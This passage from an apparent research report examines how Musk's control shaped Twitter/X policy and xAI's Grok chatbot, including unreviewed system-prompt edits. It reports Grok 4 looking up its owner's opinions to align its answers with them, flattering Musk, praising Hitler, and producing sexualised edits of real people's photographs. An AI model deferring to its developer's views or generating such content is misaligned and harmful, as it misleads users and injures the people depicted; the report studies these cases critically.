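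The measure closest to promise-keeping is how long a company's customers stay, which is at least a sign of whether the company has treated them as they expected. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi examined the length of business relationships in a study of companies that went public from 1997 to 2005. They were testing the bonding hypothesis, which holds that takeover defences reassure a company's business partners. As it predicts, companies with more important business relationships adopted more defences. The relationships also lasted longer where the company had more defences.

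A company that already has good relations with its customers may be most willing to adopt defences for their sake, in which case the defences did not cause the customers' loyalty. The defences also mostly protect a whole board from outsiders, and many of these boards could still have dismissed their chief executive. In terms of the worked example, these companies reduced *r* without giving up their veto holders.

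The customers in this study have bargaining power that most beneficiaries of an AI developer's safety promises lack. A manufacturer that buys a tenth of a supplier's output can ask about the supplier's plans, write terms into the next contract, and buy elsewhere if the supplier disappoints it. The supplier adopted its defences partly to win that business. People who have never used Grok but whose photographs it can alter have no business to withdraw when its developer changes the rules.

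## What changed when Twitter passed to a single owner?

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. PTI's *Elon Musk says Twitter will form “content moderation council”* (2022) quotes him as writing the next day that the company had not yet changed any of its content moderation policies. For about a day, the platform had the same users and rules as before, and little had changed except who controlled it. Musk then changed the staff, the finances and the rules within weeks of each other, which made the comparison less clear. The takeover is still an unusually direct test of founder control, at a platform that now belongs to an AI developer.

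### Twitter under dispersed shareholders

Twitter had a single class of shares with one vote each. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder who ran the company until 2021, owned about 2% of the shares. In 2020 the investment fund Elliott Management tried to replace him, partly because he was also running a payments company. He had to negotiate to keep his job, which he held until he left in 2021.

Twitter's policy and trust and safety teams wrote and enforced the content rules, and they also consulted outsiders. In 2016 Twitter formed a Trust and Safety Council to advise it on hate speech, child exploitation, suicide and similar problems, and by 2022 the council had around 100 member organisations, according to Michigan Public (2022). The council had no veto. Its former members stressed in their *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022) that they advised on policies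 and products and never decided what happened to a particular post or account. Still, a company that discusses its rules with a hundred outside groups is likely to hear objections before a change takes effect.

Twitter's old management also made abrupt decisions, so haste at a social network is not in itself a sign of founder control. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post article about Hunter Biden, the son of a presidential candidate, under a rule against hacked material. After an outcry it changed the rule within about two days, and Dorsey said blocking the links had been wrong. In January 2021 it permanently banned Donald Trump, then still president, two days after his supporters attacked the Capitol. Shortly before the sale it restored the account of Ye, the rapper formerly known as Kanye West, which it had locked the same month over an antisemitic post. Musk said nobody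 had consulted or informed him (NPR, 2022).

The sale removed all nine directors and made Musk the sole director and chief executive. It illustrates the danger Shleifer and Summers described, that a buyer may feel no obligation to keep a company's old promises. Musk had said publicly that he would moderate less, and Twitter's directors and shareholders still accepted his offer, which was well above the earlier market price. Dispersed control had partly protected the old rules from a chief executive's whims, but it did not protect them from a rich buyer who disliked them.

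### The promises of the first eight weeks

Musk began by making promises, and the dates show how long they lasted:

| Earlier commitment or practice | What Twitter did next | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2022: no account reinstatements before a new moderation council convenes | 19 November: restored Trump's account after a user poll | 22 days |
| 2016 onwards: consult the Trust and Safety Council | 12 December: dissolved it | About 6 years |
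| 6 November: not to ban the account that tracks Musk's jet | 14 December: suspended it | 38 days |
| No specific promise, but users could link to other social networks | 18 December: banned links to rival platforms, then withdrew the ban within about a day | Not applicable |
| 18 December: a vote on major policy changes | April 2023: deleted protections for transgender people from the hateful conduct policy | About 4 months |

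Musk said the moderation council would have "widely diverse viewpoints" and that "No major content decisions or account reinstatements will happen before that council convenes", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says Twitter will form a 'moderation council'*. He named no members and gave no timetable. Three weeks later he asked Twitter's users whether to readmit Trump. More than 15 million people voted, "yes" won narrowly, and Trump got his account back. On 23 November Musk polled users on a general amnesty for suspended accounts, and after a large majority voted for it he announced the amnesty, still without a council having met.

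The reinstatement passes all four tests for a unilateral and undeliberated reversal. The promise was specific enough to break, Musk announced both the promise and the reinstatement himself, he skipped the one review he had promised, and the poll lasted a day. The decision was unilateral even though it was put to millions of people, because the voters had no veto. Musk chose the question, the date and whether to hold a poll at all.

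Musk's explanation was that activist groups had broken an agreement not to campaign against Twitter's advertising if he set up the council. The groups denied that any such deal existed. Fortune (2022) reported that civil rights leaders who had met Musk in early November urged advertisers to stay away after Trump's return, saying Musk had broken promises he made to them at the meeting. If there was a deal, no court could enforce it, and each side now had a reason to say the other had broken its word first.

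Twitter dissolved its older advisory council on 12 December. Members were due to meet Twitter's representatives that Monday evening, but shortly beforehand they received an email saying that the council no longer existed. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a council member, said in a statement that Twitter intended to keep talking to outside groups in "bilateral or small group meetings" (CPJ (2022)). Twitter clearly did not deliberate over the decision, since the people best placed to comment learned of it too late to do so. This is a weaker example of a reversal than the others, because Twitter had consulted the council for six years but had made no known promise to keep it. It is also less certain that Musk made the decision himself.

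The jet account is much better documented. Jack Sweeney, a student, used public flight data to post the movements of Musk's plane. On 6 November Musk wrote that his commitment to free speech extended "even to not banning the account following my plane", although he considered it a risk to his safety. Twitter suspended the account five weeks later. In *Elon Musk said he wouldn’t ban the Twitter account tracking his jet*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2022) rated the suspension a full reversal of Musk's position.

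Musk gave a new reason, saying that a stalker had followed a car carrying his young son the night before, and announced that Twitter would suspend anyone who posted another person's live location. The changed rule still allowed posts giving a location that was "not same-day", Thai PBS World reported. Such a rule is defensible, and many people would support it, but the events of 14 December are harder to defend as an application of a general rule. Sweeney's accounts tracking the planes of Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg stayed up for hours after Twitter suspended the account that followed Musk's jet. Twitter suspended those accounts, and Sweeney's personal account, later that day (Fortune (2022)). The next day it also suspended several journalists who had covered the story, and Musk again let users vote on whether they could return.

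On Sunday 18 December, four days after suspending the jet account, Twitter told users that they could no longer link to Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon, Truth Social and several smaller networks. Even writing "instagram dot com" with a username was forbidden, according to Fortune (2022). Users criticised the rule immediately, including some who had defended Musk until then. Silicon Republic's *Twitter removes policy banning links to other social media sites* reports that Musk first narrowed the rule to accounts whose main purpose was promoting competitors, and that Twitter then deleted the policy page and the announcement. Its safety team polled users on whether there should be such a policy only after the deletion, and most said no.

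That evening Musk made the last of these promises, writing, "Going forward, there will be a vote for major policy changes." He apologised and said that it would not happen again, as quoted in The Week's *Twitter briefly bans linking to other social media sites*. He then asked users whether he should step down as head of Twitter and said that he would accept the result (Michigan Public (2022)). A majority voted for him to step down. He handed the post of chief executive to Linda Yaccarino the following June but kept control as owner. In April 2023, Twitter had already broken his promise of policy votes by removing the protections for transgender people without asking its users first.

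No shareholder could threaten Musk over the link ban, but users could leave and embarrass him publicly, and one day of that pressure was enough to get the ban reversed. It worked because the rule was public and directly affected millions of people. Users had no comparable way to react to a change in how Twitter ranked posts, because most of them could not see it.

### The ranking of Musk's posts

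On 12 February 2023, Musk and President Biden each posted support for the Philadelphia Eagles, who were playing in the Super Bowl. Biden's post received nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. The main source for what followed is *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer that drew on insiders and internal documents. Musk flew back to California that night to demand an explanation. At 2:36 a.m. his cousin James Musk sent engineers an urgent message asking for help with an "issue with engagement", and about 80 people eventually worked on it. Managers had warned the engineers that they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem.

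By Monday afternoon Twitter had deployed code that exempted Musk's posts from its usual filters and multiplied their ranking score by 1,000. The multiplier was known internally as a "power user multiplier", though it applied only to Musk. His posts flooded users' feeds, including those of people who did not follow him. Platformer's sources said the company later lowered the multiplier without removing it.

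There was also a technical problem. Some engineers estimated that the system was showing Musk's posts only about half as often as it should have. A week earlier, Musk had fired one of the company's two remaining principal engineers after the engineer told him that his posts were getting fewer views partly because people were less interested in him. At a company with independent directors, somebody senior might have asked why 80 people had spent the night working on the chief executive's posts.

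Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee (Fortune (2023)). On 17 February he wrote that a review of his likes and views over six months showed the claim was false, but he also mentioned a bug that briefly had some effect, as quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*.

Views of Musk's posts clearly jumped. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) compared views of Musk's and Biden's posts with their usual level in the first week of February. From 13 to 16 February, Musk's average rose to four standard deviations above that level, and Biden's did not. The proportion of viewers who liked or shared Musk's posts stayed the same, so the jump did not come from the posts becoming more appealing. Either a deliberate boost or the bug that Musk described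 would produce this pattern, and only Platformer's sources distinguish between the two.

Other measurements suggest that Musk had an advantage for longer than a few days. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the posts in people's ranked feeds with those in a chronological version. Musk's account gained far more from the ranking than any other. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) looked at the months just before Twitter became X and found that accounts Musk had interacted with reached more users through the ranked feed. The effect was large, about four additional exposures per 1,000 users, but it could have arisen without anyone programming it. A reply from one of the most-followed people on the platform draws attention to an account, and Musk may prefer to reply to accounts that are already rising.

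A second jump came in mid-2024. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) tracked engagement with Musk's account and those of other prominent political figures from January to October of that year. They found a break in engagement around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Trump for president. Views of Musk's posts then rose by 138%, compared with 57% for the other accounts. Retweets of his posts rose by 238%, compared with 152%, and likes by 186%, compared with 130%. Relative to the other accounts, his views rose by about 52% (2.38 / 1.57 = 1.52).

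This is weaker evidence of a deliberate change than the 2023 episode. 13 July was also the day of an assassination attempt on Trump, and Musk became a leading figure in the campaign that followed, so one would expect people to seek out his posts. No insider has described an order like the one in 2023. X had also restricted researchers' access to data, and Graham and Andrejevic could not be sure that they had collected every post. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read their preprint, said the data could not show whether the pattern was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm" (Iyer, 2024, *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*).

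*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched to the ranked feed moved towards more conservative opinions. There is no equivalent experiment from before Musk bought Twitter, so we cannot tell from this result whether his changes caused the effect. But the result means that whoever can alter the ranking overnight can probably influence political views.

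### Hate speech before and after the sale

Musk's critics predicted that hate speech would increase under his ownership. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *X under Musk's leadership*, using English-language posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023, a period that includes his entire time as chief executive. They searched short random intervals of each day for posts containing slurs, then discarded harmless ones using a Google tool that scores text for toxicity. In a manual check, 91 of 100 posts were clearly hateful after this filtering, compared with 44 of 100 before it. To measure overall activity on the platform, they also sampled posts containing common words such as "thing".

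The estimated weekly number of hateful posts on Twitter rose by about 50% after the purchase, from 2,179 to 3,246, while ordinary posts increased by 8%. Posts with transphobic slurs rose most, by 260%. Posts with racist slurs rose by 42%, and those with homophobic slurs by about 30%. The rise lasted until at least May 2023, so it was more than a burst of trolling in the first few weeks.

X responded to such findings by saying that it allowed more speech but limited its reach. In December 2022 Musk had claimed that views of hate speech were falling. Hickey and his co-authors could not check this directly because they had no data on views from before the purchase. They counted likes instead, which correlated fairly well with views in later data. Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, though the paper's abstract gives the increase as a doubling. Likes per hateful post rose by only 13%, so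 most of the increase came from a larger number of hateful posts. Musk's claim could be true only if views of hateful posts fell while likes rose steeply, which is possible but unlikely. X published no data that would settle the question, and it did not immediately answer The Independent's request for comment on the study.

Hickey and his colleagues did not claim that Musk's policies caused the rise. It began shortly before the sale, users may have expected looser rules and behaved accordingly, and there was also an American election in November 2022. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) also found an increase, with similar limits on what can be concluded about its cause. Retweets of a group of contentious accounts rose by 70% in the month after the purchase, compared with 28% for a comparison group.

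### What else changed in 2022

At least four other things changed along with control. *Twitter dissolves Trust and Safety Council* (Dang, 2022) reports that about 3,700 people, half of the workforce, lost their jobs, and more than 1,000 others resigned, including Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety. The purchase loaded the company with about $13 billion of debt. Many advertisers left, and by July 2023 advertising revenue had fallen by about half, according to Musk. He also had strong opinions about moderation, which another owner might not have had.

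Any of these factors could explain some of what happened. With far fewer moderators, hate speech might have increased even under a careful owner with strict rules. A buyer with no interest in politics might well have dissolved an advisory council to cut costs. But debt and lost advertising cannot easily explain the reinstatements, because a company short of money would normally try to please its advertisers, and these decisions drove more of them away. Financial pressure is an even weaker explanation for the decisions about the jet account and the ranking of Musk's posts, which mainly benefited Musk himself.

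This still doesn't separate the effects of the owner's opinions from the effects of his control. A different person with the same power might have kept the old rules for twenty years. Control let one man's opinions and moods become policy within hours, but one company with one owner cannot show how often this happens.

Musk's defenders have two good arguments. First, Twitter's old rules were less principled than they looked. Journalists to whom Musk gave internal documents in December 2022 reported that Twitter had limited the reach of some accounts without telling their owners, and that staff reviewing Trump's last posts had at first found no violation. Second, Musk was open about how the platform ranks posts. In March 2023 he published much of the ranking code, which no other platform of that size had done in such detail. Gravino and his colleagues called the February adjustments exceptionally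 transparent because Musk kept posting about them.

X's published code only partly shows how the platform selects posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced how a post reaches a user through the roughly 615,000 lines of the version released in 2025. It found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, list or setting that X had not published, and these gaps affect most decisions about which posts to filter and how to rank them. Some of the missing values multiply a post's score, so a boost for one account could exist without appearing in the code. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

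The second argument is that a single owner can correct mistakes quickly. This is true, and a committee might have taken weeks to withdraw the link ban. But a committee would probably also have objected to banning "instagram dot com" in the first place, and Twitter's old management took only about two days to back down over the New York Post. Speed is more valuable when the owner corrects other people's mistakes than when he reverses a decision he made that morning.

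By 2026, little remained of the promises from those eight weeks. The moderation council had never met, X had not revived the Trust and Safety Council, and major policy changes were not routinely put to a vote. Musk's restrictions lasted better when they suited him. X had dropped the link ban, but in 2025 it still had the rule against posting live locations, written on the day he broke his pledge about the jet. The commitment to publish ranking code lasted best. X had no legal obligation to publish the code, but it was still available for Bekavac and Mayer to audit in 2026, with the gaps they describe.

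## How far did Musk personally change Grok's answers?

In February 2023, about 80 people worked for most of a night to boost Musk's posts on Twitter. Changing Grok's answers takes only an edit to its system prompt, and someone at xAI made at least seven such edits between February and July 2025. Several favoured Musk or his opinions, but the evidence on whether he ordered them is much better for some edits than for others.

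### How an edit reaches users

The core of a chatbot is a model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that training has fixed. When a user asks Grok a question, xAI's software goes through three steps:

1. It reads the system prompt from a text file.
2. It joins the prompt, the conversation so far, the new question and any search results into one long text.
3. It uses the model to calculate how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

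Call the system prompt *s*, the rest of the text *x* and the weights *θ*. A given answer *y* then appears with probability

p(y | s, x; θ)

Editing the prompt changes only *s*. An engineer saves the new file, the servers load it within minutes, and every later conversation begins with the new text. The engineer can undo the change just as fast by deleting the line.

Retraining changes the model's weights, *θ*. Staff collect or write examples of the answers they want, run a program that adjusts the weights towards those answers, and test the result, which takes at least days and often months. The change then persists whatever the prompt contains, and nobody can read it in the weights as they could read a sentence in a prompt. xAI's risk management framework (2025) accordingly lists safety training and system prompts as separate safeguards, along with filters that check questions and answers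 on certain dangerous topics.

Editing a prompt changes a model's answers quickly but imprecisely. An instruction to distrust newspapers makes answers that rely on them less probable in every conversation, including ones its author never considered. Training also limits what a prompt can do, so the same sentence can have a large effect on one model and hardly any on another.

Grok can search the web and X, so a post Musk writes in the afternoon can also affect its answers that evening, even if no one at xAI changes the prompt or the weights.

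### The edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025 users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which Grok would display to anyone who asked. The line instructed the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Fortune (2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed on X that the line was real. He wrote that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was never involved. In another post he blamed the employee's background at OpenAI, saying the person hadn't yet fully absorbed xAI's culture.

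Babuschkin had an obvious interest in protecting Musk, but his account is plausible, because an employee can guess what the owner would like without being told. His account also means that one employee could change Grok for all its users without a second person agreeing, which is more awkward for xAI.

The same thing happened three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about unrelated topics. xAI said that the edit directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and that nobody had authorised it. It also said that whoever made the edit had circumvented the company's code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes live. Neowin noted that the company did not name the person.

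Many people suspected Musk because he was born in South Africa and had often posted about attacks on white farmers there, but nothing else publicly connects him to the edit. If the edit was unauthorised, as xAI said, he did not order it, because an order from the chief executive would have been an authorisation.

The edit was made without deliberation, whoever made it. Under xAI's review procedure, a reviewer could formally veto changes, but in practice a person with the right access could bypass the reviewer in the middle of the night. xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

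### Five changes in ten days

Musk's role is clearer in the summer of 2025. In June, an X user complained that Grok had said violence by right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

Czopek (2025) reported that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July. xAI told the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they were well substantiated. By Tuesday, users were complaining that Grok had shifted to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That same day, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler as an effective leader and called itself "MechaHitler".

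xAI kept editing for another week. Grok's various versions have separate prompts, so the changes in this table did not all apply to the same product:

| Date in July 2025 | Change to a prompt | What happened around it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Allows politically incorrect claims and warns of media bias | Musk had complained in June about "legacy media" |
| 8 | Withdraws the permission for politically incorrect claims | Grok had posted praise of Hitler |
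| 11 | Calls for more independence and less trust in mainstream media | Answers moved right again |
| 13 | Notes that Grok should not take its preferences from its developers' public remarks | Users had seen Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions |
| 15 | Restores an earlier prompt with the permission in it, and tells Grok 4 to rely on independent analysis | xAI had apologised for the posts a few days earlier |

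The cause of the antisemitic posts is less certain than this sequence suggests. Simon Willison, a programmer who has tracked the system prompts of many chatbots, first guessed that the two lines from the holiday weekend were responsible. But on 12 July xAI blamed different text, including a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that this line was not in any of the prompts xAI had published by then.

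Ian Bicking, a reader of Willison's blog, doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation, because other companies' models do not turn to racism and Nazism after a small prompt change. Willison added the objection to his post, which appears in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, and commented that even if the edit set off the behaviour, xAI must have been looser about safety than its competitors for it to have such an effect. This seems right. In terms of the formula, a careless *s* did so much damage because *θ* did little to limit its effect.

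Members of Congress asked about the same weakness in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), which gave the company until 11 August to explain how it tested its models before deployment.

### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Within two days users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Gizmodo credits the discovery to Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, who asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. While it worked, the screen displayed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views". It consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, and answered "Israel".

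Grok 4 reportedly checks Musk's views before giving its opinion, and Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. The reasoning log that Grok 4 shows users included a search of X for Musk's posts containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. A similar log, quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, contained the line "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

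Willison thought this behaviour probably did not come from an instruction by xAI to consult Musk. He asked Grok 4 for its system prompt and the description of its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt also allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to users who asked, which would be odd if xAI were hiding one. The prompt did identify the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. Willison suggested that the model had learned in training that Musk owns xAI, and so used Musk's opinion when a user asked for an opinion and it had none of its own.

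Willison also tried a variation that another user had found, replacing "who do you support" with "who should one support". Grok 4 then ran five general searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. A standing instruction to follow Musk would presumably have applied to both wordings. The behaviour was also inconsistent. When one user asked Grok 4 the original question, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". In tests by the news agency AFP, published by SpaceDaily, Grok referred to Musk on some questions but not on most. In one of the answers that did, about New York's mayoral election, it warned that a candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision".

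xAI confirmed most of Willison's explanation on 15 July. It said that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, so as to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A note in the prompt two days earlier had said that the behaviour was not the right policy for a truth-seeking AI and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). In other words, the company used the prompt as a patch while it worked on the slower remedy of retraining.

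One conflicting report, eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), covers The New York Times's investigation of Grok and describes a July instruction to give Musk's posts extra weight. The prompt Willison obtained has no such line, and the line xAI added says the opposite. Training might still have encouraged the habit, deliberately or not, but outsiders cannot check this.

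Musk could have influenced these answers without giving an order. He owns the company and has one of the most-followed accounts on X, and the model had access to both facts. His posts would still have been in its search results if he had been replaced as chief executive.

A similar cause may explain why, in November 2025, Grok rated Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and praised him extravagantly in other fields. Musk said that users had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompting, meaning questions designed to draw out absurd answers. That is plausible for some of the examples, but it does not explain why the absurd answers were so favourable to Musk.

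### The New York Times test

Individual screenshots cannot show whether Grok's politics changed overall. For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, which lets other software use the model, and inserted the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates before the questions to recreate how Grok answered in May or early July. They analysed thousands of responses, which matters because the same prompt and question can produce different answers each time.

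Replaying the same questions under old prompts helps isolate the effect of the instructions, because a consistent difference between two runs points to the instructions as its cause. The first results closely fit Musk's complaint. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it said it lacked neutral statistics. With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". This reversed the emphasis of the June answer that had annoyed Musk but did not strictly contradict it, since the June answer was about how deadly the incidents were and the July one was about their number.

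The test also showed the reversals within July. Heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first correction after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers well to the left, and that the company undid this a few days later. On 8 July, Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite". On 11 July, it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

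By 11 July, more than half of the 41 answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage of the Times article that FlowingData quotes. That means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left. If each of those 35 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten. So unless the number that moved right was well above 21, the totals alone are weak evidence of a general push to the right. The division by subject and the match between particular answers and particular complaints are more informative.

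A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same 41 questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This suggests that the public version's slant came mainly from its prompt rather than its weights. The leftward answers on social issues suggest that changing the prompt gives only limited control. "It's not that easy to control," the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times, noting that Grok produced criticism of Musk and his positions every day.

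The reporters could replay only the prompts they had, and xAI's account of 12 July showed that Grok sometimes ran on unpublished text. A replay through the API also leaves out the posts that Grok finds when answering a live question on X. The test is therefore good evidence of what the prompts did to the model, but it only approximates what users saw.

### Which changes trace back to Musk?

In the most striking case, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. According to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), Musk called this an "idiotic response" and said he would "fix that by morning". By the next morning, Grok's answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects.

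Musk probably had someone edit the prompt overnight, but two other explanations deserve some weight. Grok can answer the same question differently on a second try, although it would rarely land on Musk's own theme by chance. Grok could also search X, where Musk had just criticised the old answer and often posts about birth rates, so the new answer might have come from his posts without any edit to the prompt. Still, Musk had promised a fix and the answer changed on his schedule, which would be a coincidence under either alternative.

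The question about political violence is the next-strongest case. Musk complained in June, and the prompt changed in early July in the direction he wanted. But the new lines were general and came a few weeks later, so other people at xAI may have argued about the wording. Both cases rest on his complaint, his promise and the later answer, rather than on an order that an engineer has made public.

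There is no comparable evidence for the February and May edits. The February edit protected Musk's reputation and the May edit concerned one of his causes, but xAI denied that anyone had approved either change, and Musk's control of the company is not evidence that he did. After Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, xAI told it to stop, which also weighs against a simple account of his influence.

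Musk personally changed some of Grok's political answers, most likely by demanding edits that others carried out, but it is unclear how many. His control of the company mattered most after the posts about Hitler, when the permission for politically incorrect claims was removed from the prompt and then restored within a week. The directors of an ordinary company could have insisted that it stay out, but nobody at xAI could overrule Musk.

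Most of these edits don't count as reversals under the tests used here for X and Meta. xAI described Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", phrases too vague for any particular edit to contradict. The July prompts were arguably partisan, but it is hard to name a specific promise they broke.

xAI would not accept that they were partisan in the first place. It has a case, because most studies find that the major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, lean left when researchers give them political questions. The researchers attribute this partly to the training data and partly to methods that reward kind and fair-sounding answers. If the unedited model leaned the same way, a prompt that moved it to the right might have been a correction. The wording of the July lines gives this some support. They asked Grok to find sources representing all sides and allowed politically incorrect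 claims only when the evidence for them was good.

The Times test cannot settle whether xAI was correcting a bias, because it measures how far the answers moved, not how far they were from the truth. Whether the business version of Grok was neutral or slightly left-wing depends on where one puts the centre. But a company correcting for bias would normally start with a measure of bias, apply it to many questions and check the result before release. xAI changed course several times in ten days, and the known complaints behind the changes were about single answers that had irritated Musk. Research supported the answer about political violence that he objected to.

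### What became of the May promises

Among its promises after the "white genocide" edit, xAI said it would monitor Grok day and night. The first serious test of that promise came in July 2025, less than two months later. By xAI's own account, the faulty instructions behind the antisemitic posts were live for 16 hours, which is a long time under round-the-clock monitoring. The company's August 2025 risk framework stated that it monitored the public's interactions with Grok on X and responded rapidly to risks. Its later framework (xAI, 2026) still lists alerts based on comments on X among its ways of detecting incidents. Either document could be accurate despite the slow response in July.

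The promise of stricter review is harder to check from outside. Either the reviewers approved a line that xAI soon blamed for the July posts, or the July instructions skipped the new review and xAI broke its promise. eWeek writes that xAI blamed a rogue employee, which would suggest the instructions skipped review, but according to Willison, the company blamed the prompts.

Publishing the prompts was the most useful of the three promises, and for a while xAI did this better than almost any other developer. It put the text on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and committed to updating it regularly. Neowin described this as a first for a leading AI company, although Anthropic had published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic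 and xAI published the system prompts of their leading models. The other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, did not.

The public record had gaps even in the good period. The missing July line was the most serious, because it was the part people most needed to see. Willison concluded that xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and recommended a system that would publish each prompt automatically when it went live. He also passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, the version for subscribers paying $300 a month, would not show its instructions, though he later thought a display fault might explain this. Babuschkin had written in February that xAI left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see them.

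As of September 2026, xAI had not updated the collection of prompts on its GitHub page since 18 November 2025, six months after the promise. The collection therefore shows no response to the flattery of Musk that same week, or to the controversy over Grok's sexual images that winter. The prompts in use have probably changed since then, because the Grok 4 prompt opened by naming the model as Grok 4, and the company has since released Grok 4.5 and, on 12 August 2026, Grok 4.6, according to xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0*.

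The company was still using GitHub on 10 September 2026, when it updated its ranking code for X, almost ten months after its last change to the prompts. In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products.

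## Who decided to loosen Grok's limits on sexual images?

Grok's limits on sexual images loosened over most of 2025, through changes to hiring, training and product design, whereas the edits to its political instructions took minutes. The slower pace gave people inside the company time to object, and some did. Former employees' accounts suggest that Musk's push for more users drove the change. But no order from him is public, and it is unclear who approved the most damaging step, opening image editing to everyone on X in December.

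### From a staff waiver to an edit button

The fullest account of these changes is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post article by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. They report that in the spring of 2025, xAI asked its human data team, which helps shape Grok's responses, to sign a waiver warning that the work would expose them to sexual, violent and otherwise disturbing content. In a later note, human resources told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

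xAI had originally advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer that rule had gone. One employee heard that it was fine to label AI-made nude images, and another said that their team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. Training of this kind takes far longer to undo than an edit to a system prompt.

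In July xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion character with instructions to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". In August it launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" preset that could produce nudity. A consumer group complained to the authorities about Grok Imagine soon afterwards. At that time, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Grok CSAM Enforcement Letter CFA* (2026), Grok Imagine was a separate app that had some barriers to using photographs of real people.

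In December 2025 xAI merged its editing tools into X and gave them to anyone with an account. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, ask Grok to undress the person in it, and see the result in a public feed. In its letter, the Consumer Federation of America treats this as xAI's choice rather than a malfunction. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that no other image-altering service works like Grok.

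The "spicy" preset and the December change need separate explanations. A company can defend selling adults nude pictures of imaginary people, since nobody in the picture is harmed. Letting strangers publicly undress real people in images is much harder to defend. Good evidence that Musk wanted the preset is not evidence that he ordered the December change.

### Three million images in eleven days

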